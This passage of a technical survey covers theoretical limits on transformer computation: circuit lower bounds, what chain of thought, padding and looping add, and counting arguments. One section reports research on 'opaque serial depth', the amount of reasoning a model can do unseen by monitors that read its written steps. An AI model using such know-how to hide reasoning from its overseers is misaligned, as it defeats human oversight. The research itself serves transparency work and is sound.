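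The best lower bounds at arbitrary constant depth are on the number of wires, the connections between gates. *TC0 wires*, an index page on this open problem last checked in August 2026, lists a 1997 theorem by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks as the record. Any threshold circuit of depth d that computes parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) needs about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, with c ≈ 2.41. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million bits is about 2.7 million wires at depth 3 (n^1.07), but only about 1.002 million at depth 10 (n^1.00015).

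The known bounds on the number of gates are stronger for depth two. Kane and Williams proved in 2016 that a certain function needs about n^1.5 gates, and Chen, Tal and Wang raised the exponent to nearly 2.5 in 2026.

All of these bounds are far from superpolynomial, but for some functions a bound only slightly above linear would imply a superpolynomial one. This is because a circuit can compose a list of shuffles in blocks. Suppose a constant-depth threshold circuit could compose n shuffles with n³ wires. Composing a million shuffles directly would take 10¹⁸ wires. If the list is instead split into 10,000 blocks of 100, a small copy of the circuit can compose each block with a million wires. This uses 10¹⁰ wires in total and leaves 10,000 shuffles. Two more rounds with blocks of 100 reduce these to one shuffle and add only about 1% to the total. The resulting circuit is three times as deep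 but has about a hundred-millionth of the wires.

More rounds bring the number of wires closer to linear, and the depth stays constant as long as the number of rounds does. So if TC0 equalled NC1, then for every ε > 0, circuits of some constant depth could compose shuffles using n^(1+ε) wires. Allender and Koucký used this type of argument in 2010 to show that if, for some fixed ε > 0, evaluating formulas needs n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth, then TC0 and NC1 differ.

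In 2019, Chen and Tell lowered the requirement further by proving that TC0 and NC1 differ if, for every c > 1, some NC1-complete function needs n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires at all sufficiently large depths d. With c = 1.1 and depth 100, the required exponent is only 1.00007. The exponent's excess over 1 shrinks exponentially with depth because later rounds have fewer shuffles left to compose and can therefore use larger blocks.

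The 1997 theorem already has this form. It also applies to composing shuffles, because parity is the special case in which each 1 means "swap the first two cups" and each 0 means "do nothing". Only the constant falls short, since theorists have proved the bound for c ≈ 2.41 and need it for every c above 1. A better analysis of parity won't give the stronger bound, because parity has threshold circuits with nearly as few wires as the 1997 bound requires. The proof has to use some property of a harder function, and as of August 2026 nobody had published such a proof.

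### Limits that need no assumption

Some problems are provably outside uniform TC0. Uniform TC0 is contained in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory, and polynomial memory is known to solve problems that logarithmic memory cannot. Deciding who wins from a given position of the board game Hex on an n × n board is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, so no log-precision transformer can do it for every position in one pass. In 1999, Eric Allender proved the sharper result that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent. For a table showing which workers can do which jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

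Transformers with constant precision cannot compute even some much simpler functions. Li and colleagues showed that these networks are in AC0 when the number of layers is fixed. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, is not in AC0, so no such transformer computes it at every input length. Tracking two cups as they are swapped back and forth is the same problem, so it is also too hard, even though the swaps commute. With logarithmic precision the problem is easy, because a TC0 circuit can count the 1s and check the last binary digit of the count.

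The proof for AC0 fixes most of the input bits at random. For example, each bit might have a 45% chance of becoming 0, a 45% chance of becoming 1 and a 10% chance of staying free. An AND gate that reads 40 input bits outputs 0 if any of them is 0, so the chance that it still depends on the free bits is less than one in a billion. Gates that read only a few bits can still depend on free bits, but Håstad's switching lemma shows how to rewrite the remaining circuit with one level fewer. After enough rounds, the circuit's output no longer depends on some of the free bits, so it cannot compute parity, which depends on all of them.

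*Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked version of the parity lower bound with explicit numbers. A circuit of depth d that computes the parity of n bits needs a number of gates exponential in n^(1/(d−1)), up to a constant factor in the exponent. This limit is severe for shallow circuits but weakens as depth grows. At depth 21, n^(1/20) is only about 2 when n is a million, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model with dozens of layers computing parity on texts of ordinary length.

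Krishnan and Mossel prove another unconditional limit, for feed-forward networks that must output an exact real number. Their function assigns a prime to each of the n input bits and multiplies the square roots of the primes whose bits are 1, so 101 gives √2·√5 = √10. A network of depth d and width w computes it exactly only if w^d is at least proportional to 2ⁿ. Each route from input to output has a fixed product of weights, and the network's output is always a sum of some of these products. There are only about w^d routes, but the 2ⁿ possible outputs are linearly independent over the rationals, so they cannot all be sums of numbers from a set of fewer than 2ⁿ.

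The limit no longer holds if the network may round its answer, because TC0 circuits can compute the same function to polynomially many digits. Krishnan and Mossel also show that a similar theorem for yes-or-no answers, at every constant depth, would prove that an explicit function is outside TC0.

### Limits on the number of layers

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit for decoders, transformers in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The task is a chain of L lookups in tables in the prompt. For example, one table lists each product's maker, a second lists the city where each company had its headquarters in each year, and a third lists each city's mayor in each year. The decoder is given a product and two years and must name the mayor.

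The order of the prompt makes this hard. The mayors come first, in the largest table, followed by the headquarters, the products, and finally the two years. Positions in the early tables cannot attend to the years, so the model cannot identify the relevant entries at those positions. At the end of the prompt, the years are available, but the model must find the company before it can look up the city, and the city before it can look up the mayor.

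A decoder with L + 1 layers can solve the task even if its size grows only as a power of log n, where n is the prompt length. A decoder with L layers fails whenever H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)), where H is the number of attention heads, d is the number of entries in each head's vectors and p is the number of bits per entry. So for any fixed L, a decoder with L layers can solve the task only if its width or precision grows as a power of n.

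This result could not be proved through TC0, because for a fixed L the task is a fixed number of table lookups, which AC0 circuits can do. Chen and colleagues instead count how much information attention can move. They cut the prompt into chunks and assign each chunk to an imagined player. In each layer, a player sends queries to the players with earlier chunks and receives sums of their values. This exchange takes at most 2·H·d·p bits for each token in the querying player's chunk. The earlier players keep no record of the queries, because in a decoder no information flows from later positions to earlier ones.

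If a table holds 10,000 bits of information and the reply has only 500 bits, many different tables must produce the same reply. The proof applies this idea layer by layer. After each layer, there is a large set of possible early tables that the later players cannot tell apart, while many intermediate results remain possible. After L layers, there is still a large set of possible final tables that the last player cannot tell apart. The answer could be right for all of them only if they agreed on so many entries that the set could not be that large.

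The players may do any computation on their own chunks, so the proof doesn't need to show that a function is hard for a circuit. It does depend on information flowing only one way through the decoder. An encoder, where every position attends to the whole prompt, can combine neighbouring tables in pairs and finish in about log L layers. Chen and colleagues show that proving a comparable limit for encoders would lead to a breakthrough in circuit lower bounds.

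The bound is too weak to constrain a real model. With 64 heads, 128 entries and 16 bits, H·d·p is 131,072. The theorem's exponent for one layer is 1/16, so the limit would apply to a one-layer model of this size only on prompts of roughly 10⁸² tokens. Each extra layer divides the exponent by 16.

### What a limit says about prediction

These theorems can rule out some proposed descriptions of a network. For example, the claim that a model always gives the correct composition of the shuffles in its prompt, however many there are, is false unless TC0 equals NC1. The model still gives some answer for a long list, but the theorems do not establish what that answer is or how much computation it would take to find it without running the pass.

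A function that is too hard for the pass can still take very little computation. An ordinary program composes a million shuffles with a million table lookups, while one attention head in a decoder computes about 500 billion scores on a million tokens. The program does less work because it can take a million steps in sequence, and a predictor can do the same. Lower bounds on depth rule out functions that need too many serial steps. For the functions that a pass does compute, these bounds don't set a minimum on the total work needed to predict its output.

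## Proofs of what written reasoning steps, padding and looping add

Within a forward pass, information only moves up the stack of layers. For example, the fifth layer at one position can use the fourth layer's results from earlier positions. Writing a token returns a result to the bottom, because the program picks the token from the scores at the top of the stack and the next pass takes it in as input, so every layer can work on it again. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

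The intermediate tokens a model writes before it answers are called a chain of thought. Each token goes back into the first layer as input, so an 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens before it answers can apply about 80,000 layers in sequence. Only one token returns to the first layer at each step, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, even at constant precision. For example, four gates can decide whether exactly one of two input bits is 1. With the input 10, the text develops as follows:

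| Position | Where the token comes from | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First input bit | 1 |
| 2 | Second input bit | 0 |
| 3 | Position 1 OR position 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Position 1 AND position 2 | 0 |
| 5 | NOT position 4 | 1 |
| 6 | Position 3 AND position 5 | 1 |

The vectors that encode positions describe the circuit. For instance, the vector for position 5 records that the next gate is an AND with inputs at positions 3 and 5. Attention fetches those two values, and the feed-forward part computes the AND. Each pass computes one gate in this way, and the last token is the answer. A deeper circuit therefore needs no extra layers.

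This construction uses a different set of position vectors for each input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses one network for all lengths. The network simulates a Turing machine, the standard model of computation, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. The network cannot store the tape, so each token it generates records the machine's new state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol in the current cell, the network adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, then retrieves the symbol written on the most recent visit to that cell.

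*Transformers with intermediate steps*, a chapter of lecture notes from 2024, works through a run in which the machine writes an x in the second cell, moves right, and steps back. The moves +1, +1 and −1 sum to +1, so the machine is back at the second cell, and the record of its previous visit there contains the x.

Attention averages values instead of adding them. A total of 3 comes out as 3/10 at the tenth position and 3/20 at the twentieth, so the network can't match the two directly. Merrill and Sabharwal's network also computes 1/10 and 1/20 at those positions. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) both point in the same direction as (3, 1), so rescaling them to length 1 makes them identical.

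The proof slightly changes the standard architecture so that each layer can rescale a chosen part of its input separately. It also assumes that attention is saturated and that positions cannot attend to themselves.

### How many tokens it takes

What a network can decide depends on how the length of its chain of thought grows with the input length n:

| Tokens written | What the network can decide |
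|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About n | Every regular language, and anything else a Turing machine can decide in linear time |
| About n² | Among other things, whether a network of one-way roads leads from one town to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic chain adds little because it has few possible contents. For an input of a million tokens, such a chain could be 20 binary tokens long, which allows about a million possible chains. A circuit can try them all in parallel, find the one the network would generate, and output the corresponding answer. Li and colleagues show that this takes constant depth and polynomially many gates, so the computation stays in TC0, or in AC0 at constant precision. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic chain helps.

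Linear chains are enough for regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. The five-cup problem is an example. For the four shuffles in the earlier example, the network writes BACDE, ACDEB, CADEB and BCADE, with each pass applying one shuffle to the previous arrangement. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the written steps add computational power, because no single pass can solve this problem at every length.

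Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose such shuffles. Only the networks that wrote out the intermediate arrangements did well. Most of the others were right about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five possibilities. One comparison group received the same arrangements as training labels but did not read them back as input. Its failure suggests that the benefit came from the extra serial steps and not just from more informative training data.

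With a chain of polynomially many tokens, the network can solve exactly the problems in P. An ordinary computer can run the network for that many tokens in polynomial time, so the network can't solve anything outside P. The network can also simulate any Turing machine that runs for polynomially many steps, so it can solve every problem in P. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model for so many passes would probably be impractical.

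*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves, without any unproved assumption, that transformers can solve more problems when their chain of thought is made sufficiently longer. For any reasonable function r(n) that is at least the input length n, and any ε > 0, some problem is solvable with about r^(1+ε) tokens but not with about r. The proof starts from the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which shows that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Converting between Turing machines and transformers loses efficiency, so this theorem alone only shows that transformers can solve more problems with r⁹ tokens than with r.

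Adding filler to inputs closes the gap. With this method, one can show that if raising the exponent from 1 to 1.01 gained nothing, then raising it to 1.02 would gain nothing either, and the same would hold for 1.04, 1.08 and so on. Doubling the amount above 1 ten times takes the exponent past 9, which contradicts the first result. The theorem does not settle whether smaller increases, such as a factor of log n, also help, and it does not cover chains shorter than the input.

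Many short chains of reasoning can't always replace a long one. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a starting town is connected to exactly one of two others and the model must say which. One chain of polynomial length is enough. But if TC0 doesn't contain L, the accuracy of a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length can't stay above one half by any fixed margin as the network of towns grows. This is because each chain's answer can be computed in TC0, and so can the majority vote over those answers. In the paper's tests of an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, there was also a range in which making up for a small cut in chain length took many extra chains.

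### Padding adds room but not depth

Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a row of dots of the same length replaced the written reasoning. The model did no better than when it answered directly. The dots don't carry results back to the first layer, and because they are all known in advance, the model can process them together in one pass. They do give the model more positions to compute in. Theorists call them padding or pause tokens.

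London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved an earlier form of the equivalences that Svete and colleagues generalised. They showed that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many pause tokens compute exactly the functions in AC0 at constant precision, and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision. Each pause token stands for a gate or a wire of the circuit. Two network layers simulate one level of gates. The first copies values onto the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. A circuit with n³ gates on n = 100 input bits would need more than a million pause tokens, but no more layers than a smaller circuit of the same depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, get TC0 with a single network that handles every input length.

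Padding can't take the network beyond AC0 or TC0, because the padded text is still polynomially long and the number of layers is still fixed. London and Kanade prove that a constant-precision network needs padding to reach all of AC0, provided that the networks for different input lengths may be unrelated. Circuits whose size is some fixed power of the input length can simulate these networks when they have no padding, and AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits.

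The paper proves a weaker result for uniform networks, with a fixed number of layers and more than polynomially many pause tokens. It has no such proof for logarithmic precision. Attention already compares every pair of tokens, which takes at least n² wires, while the known lower bounds on wires for threshold circuits of arbitrary constant depth are barely above n.

They therefore trained a two-layer transformer with four heads to compute parity on strings of 20 to 300 bits. No version did better than guessing when trained only on the final answer, so they added hints. At every pause token, the network also had to predict whether the string contained at least a certain number of 1s, which is what the first level of a standard parity circuit computes. A network without pause tokens had to predict the parity of the bits read so far instead.

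With these hints, the accuracy of an ordinary decoder without pause tokens fell to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits. A version in which every position could attend to the whole string was nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and the decoder with pause tokens did better still. These results are averages over three training runs. The two decoders received different hints, so part of the gap between them may come from the hints rather than the extra positions. The experiment is evidence about what such networks learn, but a proof about what they can compute is still missing.

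### Looping adds depth without writing

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces any scores. The number of repetitions grows with the input length, but the number of weights stays fixed. Each repetition updates the full vectors at all positions, whereas a written reasoning step adds a single token.

According to earlier work summarised in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), about log n repetitions are enough to recognise every regular language and to tell whether two towns are connected. In the cups example, each repetition can carry out one round of the pairing method.

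Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers with both polynomial padding and a block repeated about (log n)^d times can solve exactly the problems in TC^d. This class is defined like TC0, except that circuit depth may grow in proportion to (log n)^d. Svete and colleagues prove the matching result for constant precision, where the circuits use only AND, OR and NOT gates. They also find that adding the same number of separate layers instead of repeating a block gives the same classes.

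The union of either family over all d is NC, the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve in a number of parallel steps bounded by a fixed power of log n. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20 and (log n)² is about 400, so these networks can use far fewer serial steps than the million needed by a chain that writes one token per input token.

With the same small number of steps, looping is at least as powerful as writing. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that (log n)^k written tokens stay within TC^(k−1), while (log n)^k repetitions reach all of TC^k. The bound on written tokens holds because, as in the argument about logarithmic chains, a circuit can try every possible stretch of log n tokens at once, so each stretch adds only constant depth. Looping is strictly more powerful if these classes differ, which nobody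 has proved.

### Predicting a long generation

Transformers that write polynomially many reasoning steps can solve every problem in P, so one of them can take the description of a circuit, evaluate it over many tokens, and end with the circuit's output. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so if an NC algorithm could always predict that last token from the prompt, NC would equal P, which most theorists doubt. By this standard, a long generation can be computationally irreducible, unlike a single pass.

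The bound on depth still holds for each token, given all the text before it. If someone has the finished text, one pass over it gives the scores at every position, so they can check in constant depth whether the network would have written each token. Without the text, the only way to find the last token may be to compute the earlier ones in order.

The proofs leave more room for reducing total work. When the chain is at least as long as the prompt, generating t tokens takes on the order of t² attention scores. A predictor can't always finish in much less than t steps, because the network can imitate a Turing machine on a problem that requires nearly t steps, and the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such problems exist. The range between t and t² remains open. Le and colleagues ask whether a Turing machine could reproduce the answer of every t-token chain in only slightly more than t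 steps. Such a method would still be serial, but for long chains it would take much less computation than running the network in the usual way.

These results concern networks with specially chosen weights and the hardest possible prompts. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions do not show that training produces networks that use written steps effectively. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting such worst-case results to real trained models a central challenge. The proofs also assume that the text so far determines the network's next token, while deployed models often pick tokens at random in proportion to their scores. A predictor would then have to estimate how often each answer comes up, because there is no single continuation to predict.

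The length of a generated text also doesn't show how many serial steps its conclusion needs. Suppose a model adds up a long list of numbers by writing out each running total, which depends on the one before. A TC0 circuit can compute the final sum directly from the prompt, without the intermediate totals.

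## Counting arguments: few serial steps, much total work

A forward pass is in TC0, so a machine with enough processors can finish it in a fixed number of rounds. But TC0 allows any polynomial number of gates, and the work of the pass is already polynomial, on the order of n² operations for n tokens. Being in TC0 therefore gives no reason to expect a method that uses fewer operations.

Membership in TC0 does guarantee a method that uses little memory, because TC0 lies inside L, but that method can be extremely slow. Suppose a feed-forward network has ten layers of 1,000 neurons, and each neuron reads all 1,000 values below it. Computing the layers in order takes 10 million multiplications and requires storing each layer's 1,000 values while computing the next. A program can instead keep one running sum per layer and recompute each value whenever it is needed. It then stores only about ten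 numbers, but a single output takes about 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, multiplications.

### Measuring the longest chain

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated the opaque serial depth of real models to find out how much a model can reason without writing anything down. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points where a person could read the intermediate result. In an ordinary transformer those points are the tokens, so opaque serial depth is the serial depth of one forward pass.

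Their method breaks the network into operations on at most two numbers. A sum of k numbers becomes a tree that adds them in pairs, which takes log₂ k steps, rounded up. A neuron with four inputs therefore takes one step to multiply them by its weights, two to add the products and one to apply its activation function. A program can do this count from the network's code alone, without the trained weights.

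Every figure is an upper bound, because finding the shallowest circuit for a given network is probably intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured four models from Gemma 3, Google's 2025 open-weight family. For the smallest of the four, Gemma 3 1B, the program gives 5,728 serial steps. A calculation by hand gives 4,490, because it includes simplifications that the program misses, such as folding a constant into a sum the network computes anyway.

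Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, lower the bound for the same model to 1,954. They count any operation on two 32-bit values as one step. Gemma's activations have 16 bits, so two fit into each 32-bit value, and a single step can multiply four activations by their weights and add the products. Calculations that can run in parallel with longer ones do not increase the number of serial steps.

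The model has 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 entries. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 73 steps:

| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values (sums over 1,152 entries) | 10 |
| Scores (dot products over 256 entries) | 9 |
| Scaling and exponential | 2 |
| Weighted sum over 512 positions | 10 |
| Division by the softmax total | 1 |
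| Output matrix (sums over 1,024 entries) | 10 |
| Rescaling and adding to the running sum | 3 |
| First feed-forward matrices (sums over 1,152 entries) | 10 |
| Activation function | 2 |
| Second feed-forward matrix (sums over 6,912 entries) | 13 |
| Rescaling and adding to the running sum | 3 |

The other four layers attend to the whole context of up to 32,768 tokens. Their weighted sums take six more steps, so each of these layers takes 79. Turning the last vector into scores and finding the highest of the 262,144 takes another 32 steps. The chain is therefore 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954 steps long.

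### A million operations per step

The same published dimensions give the total work. Each layer has about 24 million weights in its feed-forward matrices and about 3 million in its attention matrices, so the 26 layers have roughly 700 million. The final matrix adds 300 million. The model uses each of these billion weights for one multiplication and one addition, so a new token takes about 2 billion operations if the program has kept the keys and values of the earlier tokens. Dividing by the 1,954 serial steps gives about a million operations per step.

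At the full context length, attention adds roughly 0.6 billion operations per token. Running the model from scratch on a 32,768-token prompt takes about 56 trillion operations, still in 1,954 serial steps, for an average of about 29 billion operations per step.

This ratio measures how much of the work can run in parallel, but it isn't evidence that the work is necessary. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million in pairs takes an average of about 50,000 additions per round, even though the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the same sum in three operations.

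Depth also grows much more slowly than work as models get larger. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the number of entries in each vector and S the number of tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. An 80-layer model with d = 8,192 and S = 131,072 has a depth of about 6,880. Doubling d roughly quadruples the number of weights, and with it the work per token outside attention, but raises the depth by less than 5%, to 7,200. Across open-weight models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters that the model uses for each token. At that rate, a model that does sixteen times as much work per token is only about twice as deep.

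Two models that do similar amounts of work can have very different depths. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters that uses 11 billion for each token. Their program calculated a depth of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. They measured the mixture model on a much shorter text, but by their formula for the Gemma model, the shorter text accounts for only about 130 steps of the difference.

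A computation can also take many serial steps while doing little total work. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs an iterative normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. The iterations add 12,200 serial steps in total, although each run handles only 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure, because so small a calculation can hardly contain any hidden reasoning.

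The bound on depth also depends on which points in the computation count as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares an ordinary Gemma 4 model with DiffusionGemma, a related model that revises a whole block of text over many rounds. The ordinary model's depth is at most 21,235. DiffusionGemma's depth is at most 23,571 if a person can read what passes from one round to the next, and at most 608,016 if not.

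Both definitions of depth have to limit the size of the circuit, because otherwise a table listing the right output for every possible input could replace any long chain of serial steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow any size polynomial in the number of parameters. Sheffield and colleagues allow 10²⁶ gates, about 5 × 10¹⁶ times the number of operations Gemma 3 1B performs per token. A computation with low depth under either definition can therefore still involve an enormous amount of work.

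### Most shallow functions need large circuits

Claude Shannon used a counting argument in 1949 to show that almost all functions need large circuits. A function that reads 30 bits and outputs one bit can assign 0 or 1 to each of 2³⁰ possible inputs, about 1.07 billion, so there are 2^(1.07 billion) such functions.

In a circuit with 20 million gates, each gate computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, and each of its two inputs comes from one of the 30 input bits or from another gate. Describing one gate takes about 52.5 bits, so describing the whole circuit takes 1.05 billion. There are at most 2^(1.05 billion) such circuits, and together they can compute fewer than one in 2^(20 million) of the functions of 30 bits, so nearly every such function needs more than 20 million gates.

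All of these functions are still shallow, because a lookup table computes any of them in depth three. If a function of n input bits depends only on the first 3·log n of them (30 bits when n is about 1,000), its table has about n³ rows, so the function is in AC0 and hence in TC0. By the same count, nearly every such table needs on the order of n³/log n gates, whatever the depth. The argument also works with 10 in place of 3. Membership in TC0 therefore doesn't guarantee a circuit of size n^k for any fixed k, and a predictor that relied on membership alone would not be guaranteed to do less than the n² work of the pass.

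These hard functions have an arbitrary table at each input length, so they belong to the non-uniform versions of the classes. The counting argument also doesn't identify any of them. The lower bounds proved for explicit functions are much smaller. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* cites a lower bound of about 3.1n gates from 2022 and a 2026 preprint that raises it to 3.5n, and the references of *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) include one of about 4n. For an input of a million bits, the 4n bound guarantees about 4 million gates, while a typical function of 30 bits needs five times as many.

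### Counting networks

The same argument applies to networks with a given number of weights. Consider a simple language model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, whose only input is the last token. It has one weight for each ordered pair of tokens, a million in all, and a positive weight means that the second token may follow the first. Changing the sign of any weight changes the answer for one pair, so these networks can compute 2^(1,000,000) different functions.

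A pair of tokens takes 20 bits to write down. A circuit with 29,000 gates takes about 976,000 bits to describe, so circuits of that size or smaller can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions. Nearly all of the networks therefore require a circuit with more than 29,000 gates. For a network with W weights, the lower bound is roughly W/(2·log W) gates.

The feed-forward part of a transformer can store the same kind of table if each hidden neuron responds to one token and its outgoing weights hold that token's row. So transformers with W weights can also compute at least 2^(cW) different functions, for some constant c, and most of those functions have no circuit much smaller than W.

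Even if a predictor only has to be right for 90% of the million pairs, most tables still need one with more than 16,000 gates. Each predictor can serve for every table that differs from its answers in at most 100,000 places, which is about 2^(469,000) tables. Covering all the tables therefore takes at least 2^(531,000) predictors, and there are too few circuits with 16,000 gates or fewer to supply them. This assumes that every pair matters equally. In ordinary text, a small share of the pairs accounts for most of what occurs, so a predictor could do well by storing only those.

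The number of weights also limits what such a count can prove. If each of the W weights has 16 bits, there are at most 2^(16W) networks, and 16W bits are enough to identify any of them, however long the prompt is. Counting networks therefore gives no minimum for the work of attention, which grows with the prompt while the number of weights stays the same.

### Trained weights and stored facts

The count covers most settings of the weights, but training does not choose a setting at random, so a trained model may need far fewer gates. Suppose the 1,000 tokens are numbered in alphabetical order and the small model has learned that one token may follow another only if it comes later in the alphabet. The network still has a million weights, but a circuit can apply this rule by comparing two 10-bit numbers, which takes fewer than 50 gates.

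Counting can't rule out that every network a given laboratory could train has a small equivalent. If the training program and data are fixed and only a 64-bit random seed varies, training can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different networks. More circuits than that can be built from only a handful of gates, so by count alone each network could have a tiny equivalent. This doesn't make small equivalents likely, but any proof against them would have to use something about what the networks have learned.

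A second gap is that a predictor can run on an ordinary computer instead of as a circuit. Every gate in a circuit takes part in every calculation, so a stored table adds to the work even when the answer depends on one entry. An ordinary computer can look up just that entry. For the small model, it can store the million answers as a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, and read one bit per question. The count implies that a predictor for a typical table needs about a million bits of storage, but it sets no minimum on how many of those bits the predictor reads for each question.

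Real models contain both kinds of calculation. Gemma 3 1B has a table with a row of 1,152 numbers for each of its 262,144 tokens. It looks up a single row when it reads a token, but it multiplies through the whole table to score the possible next tokens, which takes about 600 million operations. In the mixture-of-experts model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested, each layer has 64 experts and uses eight of them for each token, so a pass on one token reads only about an eighth of the weights. Facts stored in a model's weights might allow further savings, since answering a question about one city requires few of the facts stored about other cities. Engineers measure how much working systems can save this way.

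### A shallow problem that needs superlinear work

The superlinear bound from OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper, whose main theorem puts that problem's exponent at 9/4, applies to element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. In the version that Go Check Yourself checked by computer, the list has 2^w items of 2w bits each, or N = 2w·2^w bits in total. For some η > 0 and all sufficiently large w, every circuit of two-input gates that solves the problem has more than (N·w^η − 3N)/4 gates. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, gives the bound in the same form, credits the version for ordinary circuits to Weis, and extends it to certain encodings of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of inputs makes a logical formula true.

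"Superlinear" here refers to the number of input bits. Faisal describes n as the size of the list, but a superlinear bound in the number of items could be trivial. With w = 20, the list has about a million items of 40 bits each. The answer can depend on every bit, so a circuit needs about 40 gates per item just to read them all. Longer lists need longer items, so the number of gates per item grows with the logarithm of the list's length. The new theorem shows that the number of gates per bit must also grow.

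The formula may guarantee nothing for lists small enough to store. The proof works by contradiction, so it gives no value for η, and the bound is positive only when w^η is greater than 3. If η were 0.1, w would have to exceed 59,000, and the list would have more than 2^(59,000) items.

Element distinctness also shows that a circuit can reduce its depth by doing more total work. For a list with w = 20, a circuit can compare all 550 billion pairs at once. Built from two-input gates, this circuit has a depth of only 46 but needs about 44 trillion gates. A standard sorting circuit puts equal items next to each other and then compares only neighbours. It needs roughly 35 billion gates, about a thousandth as many, but has a depth of about 3,000.

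Since the problem is in AC0, a specific function in one of the shallowest circuit classes is now proven to need total work that grows faster than its input size. That work can exceed linear growth by at most a factor of about log N, because sorting circuits with on the order of N·log N gates exist. Attention computes on the order of n² scores for n tokens, so a lower bound this close to linear does not rule out a predictor that does far less work.

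The circuit bound doesn't imply a similar bound on running time either. Converting t steps of a Turing machine into a circuit multiplies the size by about log t, which is at least as large as the factor by which the bound exceeds linear size. An ordinary program can add the items one by one to a hash table, which sends equal items to the same slot, and check for a match each time. For a million items, this typically takes a few million memory accesses.

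## Reductions: how fast attention can be computed at all

Unlike counting arguments, reductions give a lower bound on the work needed to compute attention, though the bound is conditional. They show that a much faster algorithm for attention would also solve some other problem much faster than any known algorithm. If that problem is as hard as it seems, no such algorithm for attention exists.

Theorists call these reductions fine-grained because they track exact powers of n. Problems that take n² and n^1.9 steps are both in P, but for a million tokens the second takes about a quarter as many steps. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, treats the hardness assumptions behind such results as markers of how far algorithms have come rather than as dogma. AI systems helped refute several of these assumptions in the autumn of 2026, so it matters which one each bound on attention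 uses.

### The Orthogonal Vectors problem

The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to decide, given two lists of n vectors with d coordinates that are each 0 or 1, whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no coordinate where both are 1. For example, if the vectors record the hours in which employees and clients are busy, with 1 meaning busy, the problem is to decide whether some employee and some client are never busy in the same hour. Checking every pair takes about n²·d steps.

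According to the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves every input in n^(2−ε) steps when the vectors have c·log n coordinates. The k-OV conjecture extends this to k lists, with a bound of n^(k−ε) steps. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* credits Abboud, Williams and Yu with the best known algorithm for two lists, which takes n^(2 − 1/O(log c)) steps. The exponent is below 2 for any fixed c but approaches 2 as c grows.

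### One attention head

Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, connected this problem to attention through the exponential in softmax. They first reduce it to the problem of deciding whether any pair of vectors, one from each list, has at least t coordinates where both are 1. They use the first list as the queries and the second, multiplied by a constant C, as the keys, so a pair with s such coordinates gets a score of C·s.

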